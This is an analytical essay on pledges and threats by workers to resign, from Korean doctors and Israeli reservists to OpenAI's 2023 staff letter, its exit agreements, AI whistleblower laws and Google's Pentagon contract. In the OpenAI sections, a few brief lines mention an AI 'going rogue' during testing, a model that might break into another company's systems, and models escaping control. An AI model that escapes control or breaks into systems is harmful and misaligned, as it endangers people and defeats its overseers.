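The walkout did not stop the policy in its first year, and medical schools admitted about 1,500 extra students for 2025. In April 2025, after the president behind the plan had lost office, the government cut the 2026 intake back to 3,058, mainly to end a boycott by medical students. Most trainees went back that September. They got much of what they wanted, but they missed about 18 months of training, and during that time hospitals cancelled operations and patients waited.

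### Israeli reservists

In 2023 Israel's government tried to reduce the power of its courts. The air force depended on reserve pilots who volunteered to train and fly more than the law required, so they could stop without disobeying an order. In March most of the reserve pilots in one elite squadron said they would miss a day's training. The defence minister then called for a halt to the legislation because the dispute was harming the army. The prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced that he was dismissing the minister, which set off enormous protests and a general strike. Netanyahu then paused the legislation. The pilots were only one part of the national revolt that led to the pause.

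In July the government brought back one part of the plan, a law to stop courts from overruling ministers' decisions as unreasonable. Three days before the vote, 1,142 air force reservists signed a letter saying they would suspend their volunteer service if it passed. A protest group, Brothers in Arms, announced that 10,000 reservists from other units would do the same. Parliament passed the law on 24 July.

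The army has never published a full count of the reservists who stopped serving. It acknowledged that more were asking to stop, and warned that the damage to its readiness would grow if the absences continued. Even a complete list of that summer's absences would have been hard to interpret, because a signer with no training due until September had not yet had anything to refuse. Some reservists certainly kept the pledge, but the share who did is unknown.

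Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October. The protest groups told their members to report for duty the same day, and very large numbers did. Reporting did not break the July pledge, which covered volunteer service, not emergency call-ups. Even a reservist who had promised to refuse all service would have had an honest reason to reconsider, because the attack was a serious new event unrelated to any personal gain. The Supreme Court struck down the law in January 2024 by eight votes to seven.

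### When group threats succeed

| Case | Notice before the trigger | Who threatened | Who left | Employer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance, 2004 | None known | Several senior officials | Nobody | Changed the programme within a week |
| Acting attorney general, 2021 | A few hours | Most of the department's leadership | Nobody | Dropped the plan that evening |
| Adams case, 2025 | None (threat followed the order) | Sassoon | At least 10 | Found another lawyer |
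| Finnish nurses, 2007 | Five weeks | 12,000 to 13,000 | Nobody | Passed an emergency law, then settled |
| South Korean trainees, 2024 | Two weeks or more | 86% of 4,200 polled | About 12,000 | Held out for over a year, then reversed |
| Israeli reservists, July 2023 | Three days | 1,142 in the air force letter | Unknown | Passed the law |

The cases in this table can help explain why some threats worked but, like the AI cases, they can't show how often threats work. These disputes are famous because a president backed down or thousands of people walked out, and even Mueller's letter became public only because investigators later looked into the programme.

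How much the employer or government would have to give up explains much of whether it gave in. Finland's municipalities could end their dispute with money, and Trump could end his by leaving Rosen in place for 17 days, but Israel's government would have had to abandon a central part of its programme. An AI company asked to drop one contract is in a position closer to that of the Finnish employers, while one asked to stop building more capable models is closer to the Israeli government.

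In nearly all of these cases the workers had scarce skills, as employees of AI companies do. The financial stakes differ much more. The nurses risked their wages and some job security, and the trainees lost income and time, but none of them had to forfeit shares worth many years' pay. The OpenAI staff who threatened to leave in 2023 are a better comparison in that respect.

The nurses and trainees also had organisations that could poll members, set a date and bargain for everyone. Prosecutors had a professional duty independent of their employer. Sassoon could argue that the law did not support dismissing the case, and other lawyers could check her reasoning. AI researchers have no licence to lose and no agreed code for when to refuse an order, so each has to argue from personal conscience.

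The law can also make a threat to leave harder to carry out. Finland could order nurses back to work, South Korea could threaten doctors with prison, and Israel could call up its reservists. No AI company has similar power over an engineer who has resigned. The nurses, doctors and reservists also had a strong moral reason to return, because patients or soldiers might have died in their absence. An engineer who stops building a weapons system usually doesn't have that worry.

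The nurses' method is the easiest part to copy. An ordinary pledge requires a person to act when the trigger occurs, so someone who hesitates or has second thoughts stays by default. The nurses' resignations were dated and would take effect unless the union withdrew them, so a nurse who did nothing would be out of a job. An engineer could get a similar effect by giving a signed resignation letter to a trusted friend outside the company, with instructions to deliver it if the company abolishes its safety board. The engineer could still ask for the letter back, but would have to explain why to someone who remembered the promise.

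## OpenAI: the 2023 threat to resign and the cost of speaking out

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees threatened to resign after the board dismissed their chief executive. Their threat was much looser than the Finnish nurses' had been, and they got most of what they wanted within about two days.

### The letter to the board

The board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November. Over the weekend, talks about his return failed, and the board replaced its interim chief executive, Mira Murati. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then said it would hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to lead a new AI team. On Monday OpenAI's staff published a letter to the board. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* gave an early count of nearly 500 signatures from the company's more than 700 employees. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%)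 had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes the signers as saying they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft. Two sentences later they wrote, "We will take this step imminently", unless all current board members resigned, the board appointed two new lead independent directors, and it reinstated Altman and Brockman. Only the second statement committed them to leaving, so if the board had refused, a signer who stayed could have cited the first to justify staying. "Imminently" was also a vague deadline, but the trigger was much clearer because anyone could see whether the directors had gone.

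Fortune (2023) reported that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also signed. He sat on the board that had dismissed Altman, so he was demanding his own resignation. The other three directors were still refusing to leave on Tuesday. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, following pressure from employees and investors, according to Fortune (2025).

The outcome is *employer gave way*, though it can't be credited to the letter alone, because investors were pressing for the same thing. The board also met only part of the demand, since one of the three directors, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat. Read literally, the letter still required its signers to leave. They stayed, but it would be pedantic to call that a broken promise when they had got the chief executive they wanted.

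Microsoft's job offer helps explain why the threat was so powerful. In the letter, the staff accused the board of telling managers that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". Directors who believed that should have been hard to frighten with resignations alone. But Microsoft had promised everyone at OpenAI a job, so the staff could have continued the same work at a company the directors did not control. If the board had held out, it would have lost its influence over the technology without slowing it down. People who resign over safety can't easily make this threat, because they usually don't want a rival to finish the work.

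### Why money pointed towards signing

An employee who resigns on principle normally loses pay, colleagues and equity. OpenAI's staff expected to keep their pay and colleagues by moving to Microsoft, and signing the letter was a way to protect their equity. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a deal that would let employees sell shares at an $86 billion valuation, and Altman's dismissal put that price in doubt. The deal went ahead once he returned (Heeter and Clark, *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*), and staff got an extra month, until 5 January 2024, to take part (HR Katha, *No change in OpenAI's tender offer plan for employees*, 2023).

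To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an employee hoped to sell $1 million of shares, and the sale had a 90% chance of going ahead if Altman returned but only a 10% chance if he did not. If the letter raised the chance of his return from 30% to 80%, it would have raised the employee's expected proceeds by $400,000, from $340,000 to $740,000, whatever they thought of the board.

Leaving would have been much less attractive than signing the letter. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), relaying a Business Insider report, describes staff who disliked the idea of working at Microsoft, which they saw as bureaucratic, and feared losing money by moving there. An employee could therefore sign enthusiastically without wanting to leave, and nobody can say how many of the 747 would have left.

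One more signature among hundreds hardly changed the odds, so money doesn't fully explain why any particular person signed. Social pressure may be part of the reason. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who did not sign, later said there had been pressure to do so. He agreed that the board should resign, but objected that the letter did not require the new board to be independent. OpenAI had since fired him over an alleged leak, so he was not a neutral witness. His account is still plausible, because by Monday night only 23 names were missing and colleagues could work out whose they were.

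The 97% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many AI employees would act on a safety pledge. Employees who had pledged to resign over a weapons contract would have to do so without a job offer for everyone, and their shares would give them a reason to stay.

### The exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper revealed the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. According to Piper's summary, which Willison reproduces, it barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity.

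Vested equity is supposed to belong to the employee already. In the engineer's case, resigning over the weapons contract costs $1.4 million, while staying after publicly drawing a hard line costs $1.7 million, so the engineer leaves. Suppose the engineer also owns $2 million in vested shares. Under an agreement like OpenAI's, leaving quietly still costs $1.4 million, but leaving and criticising the company costs $3.4 million, because the engineer also loses those shares. The engineer would then keep a promise to resign, but would have a strong reason to break at least part of a promise to resign and explain why.

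OpenAI also kept the terms secret from current staff, so an employee who promised to speak out could not have taken this cost into account. When a researcher left without commenting, outsiders could not tell whether they had nothing to say or had agreed to the terms.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity to keep the right to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press coverage, and he kept the equity. His refusal still counts as costly, because he made it without knowing how it would turn out.

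Altman wrote on X that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and that he had not known about the threat to take it back. Vox then published the April 2023 incorporation papers, signed by Altman, for the company that handles OpenAI's equity. Business Insider reported that the papers gave the company almost unlimited power to take equity back from former employees. Altman may have signed without reading closely, though the passages granting this power appeared several times.

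OpenAI could also pressure employees by excluding them from share sales, since they could sell shares only when the company arranged a sale. In documents it sent to one former employee, the company warned that he could not take part in future sales unless he signed, according to Vox's report as reposted by North County Cruisers. Someone excluded from these sales would still own shares but might wait years to sell them.

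OpenAI apologised, removed the terms and released most former employees from their promises not to criticise it. In June 2024, some still worried that the company might not let them sell their equity. Newsio (2024), citing CNBC, reports that OpenAI would probably limit its "donation rounds", in which people give vested equity to charity, to current staff. The buyback in August 2026 did include former employees. Jacob Coxon still held OpenAI equity when he quit Anthropic that year and spoke publicly about the dangers of AI, which would have been riskier under the old terms.

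In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to let people go public if other channels failed.

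The signers promised nothing about their own conduct, but the letter would help people who have pledged to act if their company crosses a line. An employee who has pledged to warn the public about a danger needs some assurance that they will not lose their savings for doing so.

### Had the people who left set a condition beforehand?

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 (Fortune, 2024) and left after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. His departure can't count as a kept pledge because there is no known record of him saying in advance what would make him leave, though his refusal looks like he was keeping a promise to himself.

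The same is true of Jan Leike, who led the company's work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported his May 2024 resignation in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities for some time until they reached a breaking point. In 2023 OpenAI had publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to the team he led with Sutskever, so he could have said that he would leave if the team had not received a certain amount by a certain date, but he is not known to have done so.

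William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, came closer to setting a condition. In 2023 the company circulated a draft of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that defines the "critical" level of risk. The draft did not rule out releasing a model at that level. A senior executive asked whether staff couldn't imagine a situation where they would want to release one. The question disturbed Saunders, and he began to work out principles for such decisions. He and several colleagues argued for a promise not to release models at the two highest levels of risk unless the company first reduced the danger, and OpenAI adopted one.

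Arguing inside the company worked in that case, and no one is known to have threatened to quit over it. Saunders was still unhappy that the chief executive would make the final decision. He eventually resigned because he had lost trust in the leadership, and published his principles afterwards. He had meant to leave fairly quietly, to avoid causing trouble for those who stayed, but the exit agreement, which was meant to prevent criticism, destroyed what trust he had left and helped make him a critic. He later wrote that many or all of those who had spoken up in the discussion of the draft had left too, so the company may have few people left who remember why employees asked for the promise.

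Fortune reported that at least eight more researchers, including the co-founder John Schulman, had left by August 2024. That October, Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing the company and society for advanced AI, was leaving. The article also covered Suchir Balaji, a former researcher who alleged that OpenAI had broken copyright law in training its models. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who announced his departure in January 2025, called the race to build human-level AI a risky gamble. None of these people is known to have said in advance what would make them quit or speak out.

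The departures of 2026 did not follow any known pledge either. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, resigned that February in a New York Times essay, citing "deep reservations" about the company's advertising strategy and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users. The robotics manager who quit in March also gave a specific reason, the Pentagon agreement.

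David Robinson left OpenAI in October after three and a half years there, having written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup stop a single mistake from causing a disaster. He also cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing, but he was objecting to how the company worked rather than to one decision.

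| Who left | When | Main reason given | A specific company decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders | Early 2024 | Lost trust in the leadership | No |
| Kokotajlo | April 2024 | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly | No |
| Leike | May 2024 | Products had taken priority over safety | No |
| Hitzig | February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | Yes |
| Robotics manager | March 2026 | The Pentagon agreement | Yes |
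| Robinson | October 2026 | Too little care between launches | No |

Four of the six described a gradual loss of confidence. No single decision seems to have made them leave, so a list of hard lines might never have given them a reason to go. This is the best argument for keeping a soft line alongside the hard ones. An employee could also set a measurable limit on a slow decline, for example by promising to leave if two launches in one year go ahead before the safety team has finished its tests.

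None of the six wrote that they had always said they would leave if this happened. People who resign in public usually explain themselves at length, and such a statement would have made their explanations more persuasive. The omission is weak evidence that most of them had set no such line, though any of them may have had a private one they never mentioned.

### Speaking out and staying

Some employees would rather stay and object publicly than quit. Two disputes in 2026 show how hard it is to know what happens to people who try. In one, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January, within weeks of when she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger whistleblower laws, point out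 that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation.

The three researchers OpenAI fired in October, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had all posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, a non-profit it had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to keep advanced AI systems monitorable, and the three wrote that he had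 removed sensitive details before sharing material.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages. The researchers said they feared that the firings had made colleagues less willing to speak freely. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because colleagues can't see the messages either. An employee who has pledged to speak out now has to guess where the company draws the line between criticism and a breach of confidentiality, and could be fired for guessing wrong.

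### What California law protects

California's SB 53, an AI safety law in force since January 2026, gives some of these employees protection they did not have in 2024. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Any employee of such a company can report a violation of the law to the government or to someone in the company with authority over the problem. SB 53 requires the large companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a company violates the law if it fails to comply with its framework, fails to report a serious incident on time, or makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk. So if OpenAI's published framework required a pause at the critical level and the company carried on, an engineer could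 report it with legal protection. The company could still avoid a violation by rewriting the framework, as long as it published a justification.

SB 53 also protects some reports about conduct that breaks no law, but only from employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. That might cover much of the company or only a small safety team, and a court may have to decide which. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, argue that a generous interpretation by the state could make up for much of the law's weakness. The danger must also be catastrophic, meaning a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human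 oversight, or escaping control.

Those limits exclude many likely reasons for speaking out. A safety researcher who warned in June 2026 that a model might break into another company's systems would have needed reasonable cause to expect damage on that scale. Hitzig's objection to advertising would not qualify, and neither would Robinson's general complaint about a lack of care, unless he could tie it to a specific catastrophic danger. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the engineer would probably have no protection for speaking out about a lawful weapons contract.

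Legal protection also depends on whom an employee tells. Under the text printed by FindLaw, a covered employee can go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. An engineer who has promised to "tell the public" would therefore be safer promising to tell the attorney general first, although the public might never hear about the problem.

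Where the law does apply, it makes retaliation somewhat easier to prove. An employee has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway. Courts can temporarily block retaliation while a case continues, and large companies must run an anonymous reporting channel. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is negligible for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Possible damages from a lawsuit are a stronger deterrent.

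Early drafts of the law protected contractors as well as employees, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The final law leaves contractors out, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

### Federal proposals and European law

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, introduced in May 2025, would cover much more of the lawful but reckless conduct that worries AI staff. Its definition of an "AI violation" includes failing to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, with no minimum number of deaths. The researcher who warned about a break-in would be much more likely to be protected. Robinson's complaint about culture might still be too general, because the danger must be specific.

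The bill would also cover former employees and independent contractors, as AIWI notes, and stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration. It would protect reports made inside the company, to regulators and to Congress. In June 2026 two senators proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave them a better chance of a vote. Neither version is known to have become law. Another bipartisan draft from that month would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on its final wording, that draft could weaken California's protections before Congress replaces them.

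The European Union relies on a general whistleblower directive from 2019, which has explicitly covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors and former workers, as well as relatives who could suffer retaliation at work, which could matter to couples who both work in AI. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the person reasonably believes the public faces an imminent danger.

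The directive covers only reports about a breach of EU law or conduct that defeats that law's purpose, so some reckless acts fall outside it. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so recklessness about those risks may be a breach. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so an engineer in Europe has little protection for objecting to a weapons contract. Staff in San Francisco can't count on the directive, since it works mainly through the national laws of EU countries.

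None of these laws compensates employees who resign voluntarily or requires a company to keep vesting their shares. An OpenAI engineer who pledged to report a breach of the company's safety framework to the attorney general within a week could have some legal protection for doing so. Whether the engineer could keep a pledge to resign over a lawful contract would still depend on their savings.

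## Google: the 2018 weapons pledge and the 2026 Pentagon contract

Google signed a contract of this kind in April 2026, agreeing to let the Pentagon use its AI models for classified work. In 2018, some of its most senior researchers had publicly promised to have nothing to do with weapons that choose their own targets. This is the closest case at an AI company to the engineer's pledge, although the researchers' promise was vaguer and didn't mention quitting.

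### What the signers promised

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, launched its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* in Stockholm on 18 July 2018, the month after Google said it would give up Project Maven. Signers promised to "neither participate in nor support" efforts to develop, make, sell or use lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

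The Future of Life Institute (2018) listed Demis Hassabis among the first 2,400 individual signers and Google DeepMind among more than 160 organisations. Common Dreams (2018) also named Jeff Dean and DeepMind's other two founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, as signers. The list has since grown to 5,218 signatures.

The weapons pledge applied from the day people signed it and didn't depend on a later event, much like the physicists' promise to refuse Star Wars money. But it was harder to apply, because a physicist knew whether a grant came from the SDI office, while the word "support" in the weapons pledge was vague. A signer who designs a targeting system is clearly participating, but "support" could cover anything from lobbying for the weapons to working for a company that sells software to an army. The signers didn't promise to resign, refuse particular tasks or speak out. If merely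 working for such a company isn't support, a signer could stay there and keep the pledge by avoiding military projects.

### The end of Google's own ban

Keeping the pledge required almost nothing of Google's researchers while the company itself refused to build weapons. Google's 2018 principles ruled out AI for weapons mainly meant to injure people and for surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025, Hassabis co-wrote the announcement of new principles that contained neither ban. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, summarising a Guardian report, also describes the change as Google dropping its promise.

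An interviewer later asked Hassabis whether he had compromised, since Google had agreed when it bought DeepMind in 2014 not to use the lab's technology for military purposes. He said he had not. He pointed to a more dangerous world and argued that working with governments helped the company work with regulated industries such as banking and health care. He added that the company still had to respect international law and human rights. "Nothing's changed about our principles," he said. Alex Turner, the researcher who later resigned over the Pentagon contract, objects that Hassabis had just removed two prohibitions from those principles. Employees who read a list of things Google would not do had no reason to think the bans were only applications of a principle of weighing benefits against harms, though Hassabis could reply that this had always been the principle.

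Early in 2026 the Pentagon began pressing AI companies to accept contracts that allowed any lawful use of their products. Anthropic's contract barred domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the company refused to give up those terms. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all accepted terms similar to those the Pentagon wanted. Google's executives could therefore see how the Pentagon might respond if they refused, and could tell their staff that nearly everyone else had agreed.

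Google's employees protested while the company was still negotiating. In late February, Turner and a few friends gathered about 250 signatures from DeepMind and Google's research division on a petition to Dean, the chief scientist. They asked him to "do everything in your power" to stop any deal that crossed their red lines. The New York Times reported on the petition and quoted it, but the signature count comes from Turner.

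In March Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon. Turner says he recruited eight of the 18 DeepMind employees who signed it. The brief seems to have worried the Pentagon more than it worried Google. According to The New York Times, some Pentagon officials remembered Maven and feared that Google might back out again, and Google employees' signatures added to their concern.

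The last and largest protest was a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse this kind of work. More than 560 employees published it on Monday 27 April, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. The number of signers eventually passed 600. Twenty directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed openly, as IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports, and the signers argued that Google should "reject any classified workloads". Turner signed although he thought the demand too broad. The letter came too late to have much effect, because Google amended its Pentagon contract to cover classified networks the same day, according to Tom's Hardware.

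### What the contract allows

The Information, a technology news site, reported the terms, but Reuters could not verify the report (The Jerusalem Post). Google confirmed the deal on the Tuesday (The Next Web). On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). So the contract exists, but outsiders know its wording only from press reports.

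Under the reported terms, the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The two sides agree that the AI "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States or autonomous weapons, including target selection, without "appropriate human oversight and control".

The clause and the pledge both concern weapons that act without human control, so a defender of the contract could say they nearly match. But the clause may not be enforceable if the Pentagon ignores it. Lawyers usually write "shall not" or "must not" to create a duty, and a court could treat "should not" as a recommendation. Turner considers the clause non-binding for this reason. The parties also left "appropriate" undefined. The Pentagon's own policy on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and does not ban such weapons,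 so an officer could comply with both documents while using a system that the signers of the pledge would strongly oppose.

Google also accepted that the agreement does not give it "any right to control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. It promised to help adjust its safety settings and filters on request. If the Pentagon and Google disagreed about whether a drone had enough human oversight, the Pentagon would decide.

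Google might not even find out about the disagreement. The company described the arrangement as access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms. Turner suspects that the models run on military servers with no connection to Google, so nobody at Google can see what officers ask them to do, but he says this is a guess. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, also thinks Google can see little of how the Pentagon uses its AI.

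### Turner's plan for Jeff Dean

Turner first wrote to Dean in February about a separate issue, Google's sales to immigration agencies. Dean suggested emailing Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Turner emailed all three, and none of them replied.

By March he wanted Dean to threaten to leave. He reasoned that Dean, having promised not to support autonomous weapons, could not stay at Google if it signed a deal for all lawful uses, and so had in a sense already agreed to quit. The pledge had been public for eight years but had given Pichai no particular reason to expect a resignation. If Dean told Pichai that he would resign, the pledge could help deter Google from signing.

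According to Turner, several senior employees signalled that they would take a firm stand if Dean did. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal, because he feared that merely demanding that Google not sign a bad deal would lead to a bad contract that looked better. He proposed that Google's AI should not go into systems that attack targets without appropriate human control over each engagement. The eventual contract also used the vague word "appropriate", but Turner's draft added a neutral auditor to check compliance. Under his proposal, the chief scientist would appoint a seven-member body to advise on military contracts, and if management overruled it, the company's AI staff would be told in a yearly report.

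Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and proposed that he head this body. Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner declines to describe the rest of the conversation. On 1 April Turner wrote to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy employees evaluate the proposal. Their staff seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. Google signed the contract within four weeks.

Turner is the only source for much of this account. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published on 15 July, he warns readers that they cannot verify how he characterises private conversations. The pledge, the brief and the contract are on the public record, and Fortune quoted a post he wrote when the deal became known, in which he said he had "spent the last 2 months trying to prevent this". But no one else has publicly confirmed the senior employees' offers of support, what he and Dean discussed at lunch,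 or Hassabis's instruction.

Turner also infers that Dean never threatened to quit, because he thinks a threat would probably have won at least one binding clause. That is plausible but far from certain, since Pichai may not have believed such a threat, or may have feared the Pentagon more than losing Dean. Officials in the Justice Department disputes of 2004 and 2021 later testified about who had threatened what, but nobody at Google has done so.

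### Whether staying broke the pledge

Turner argues that the signers who stayed are supporting autonomous weapons, because they help build one of the world's best AI systems and their company supplies it to a military that wants such weapons and has not agreed to any enforceable limit. Turner says the Pentagon asked for more money for autonomous weapons in 2026 than for the Marine Corps. The wording of the pledge strengthens this argument. The signers promised not to "participate" in making these weapons and also not to "support" them, so they must have meant to rule out something short of building the weapons themselves.

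A signer could answer that a contract for general-purpose software isn't a contract for weapons. Most officers who use Gemini, Google's AI model, may be summarising reports or planning deliveries. If supplying an army with software counts as supporting every weapon it owns, then people who sell it laptops also support autonomous weapons. By that standard, the signers at Google would have broken their promise well before April, because about three million Pentagon personnel already had access to Gemini on unclassified systems.

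Google's conduct in another Pentagon project gives this answer some support. The company entered a $100 million prize contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, and its proposal was among the successful ones, but it withdrew on 11 February 2026. It officially blamed a lack of "resourcing", but Bloomberg, as quoted by Turner, reported that records showed the decision followed an internal ethics review. So Google, or at least its reviewers, still treated openly weapons-related work differently from general sales. Turner welcomes the withdrawal but points out that a contract for all lawful uses gives reviewers no specific use to assess, since the Pentagon doesn't have to tell Google that it is about to put Gemini in a drone.

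The comparison with laptops is weaker than it looks, because an AI model, unlike a laptop, might choose a target. But the signers' strongest defence is that nobody has publicly shown that the Pentagon has used Gemini in an autonomous weapon. If someone did, a signer who kept improving the model for the Pentagon would have little defence left. That evidence may well stay classified, though, so it makes little sense to wait for it. Turner writes that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility", which seems right about people who helped make it hard to see how the model is used, but less fair to a researcher who first read about the contract in the news.

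The strength of the case therefore depends on the signer's job. A signer who studies proteins at DeepMind can reasonably claim to be supporting nothing of the kind. Dean co-led the Gemini project, and Hassabis ran the laboratory that builds it, so they would need a better answer. DeepMind's own signature is the hardest to explain, because it can't attribute the decision to other parts of Google when its main product is what the Pentagon is getting. However, DeepMind was a separate research laboratory in 2018, and it became responsible for Gemini only after Google merged it with the company's other main AI group in 2023.

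The same question applies to Elon Musk, who signed the pledge in 2018 and whose company, xAI, accepted similar terms from the Pentagon. Because Musk controlled xAI, he cannot say, as an employee could, that someone else made the decision.

No signer at Google appears to have replied publicly to Turner's argument. Hassabis's interview comes closest, but he was defending the change to Google's principles in 2025, and he did not mention his own signature. He has not said that the pledge allows the contract, which would make this an open disagreement about what he promised. Nor has he said that the state of the world has changed his mind about autonomous weapons, which would amount to renouncing the pledge.

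The outcome for the signers who stayed is *trigger disputed*. A stricter reader could call Hassabis's pledge broken, but that depends on what "support" means, which the signers never defined. They could have avoided much of the argument by adding a sentence such as "I will leave any employer that sells AI to a military without an enforceable ban on these weapons."

Dean left in August, 14 weeks after Google signed the contract, which makes his case still harder to classify. He has not publicly given the contract as his reason. If he had, his pledge would count as kept, though late.

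### The people who resigned over it

Turner isn't known to have set a condition for leaving before the dispute began. He started thinking about leaving in February, when he realised that Google would probably sign, and believes he would have stayed a few more months if it hadn't signed. He turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published his essay. His account of his motives is more believable because he didn't leave for a better offer.

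In July he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android. Turner quotes Mayrhofer as saying that management "has lost its moral compass", and reports that Mayrhofer would serve out his notice until August. Neither man appears to have been keeping an earlier promise.

More people left in October. Kirsch resigned early that month and told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for classified military work or for developing superintelligence. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, left about two weeks later. The BBC also spoke to others who had left or were leaving over the military contracts, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

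Liguori's case shows that a long delay between a trigger and a resignation can make the two seem less connected than they were. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she combined sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after the deal became public. She did not resign for almost six months, but in the meantime she took part in a union campaign against military work. She also had older objections. She worked on making electricity grids more efficient, and told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she had come to see this as "building the nice face of the devil" while Google sold cloud services to Israel's government.

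She took a legal risk by explaining herself, because her employment contract barred her from criticising the company for the rest of her life. OpenAI's old exit agreement was similar, but DeepMind's staff accepted the restriction when they took the job, so they could not avoid it by refusing to sign an agreement when they left. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the company began looking at amending the contracts retroactively after she published the terms. The clause may explain why some people left without giving a reason. It does not explain the silence of senior signers who stayed, because they could have defended the Pentagon contract without criticising anyone.

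A DeepMind employee told the BBC that many people who had joined for the original mission could leave, but that enough people were starting their careers to replace them. If so, objectors might leave one by one without causing the company much difficulty, which is a good reason for those who remain to organise.

### The union drive and the research strikes

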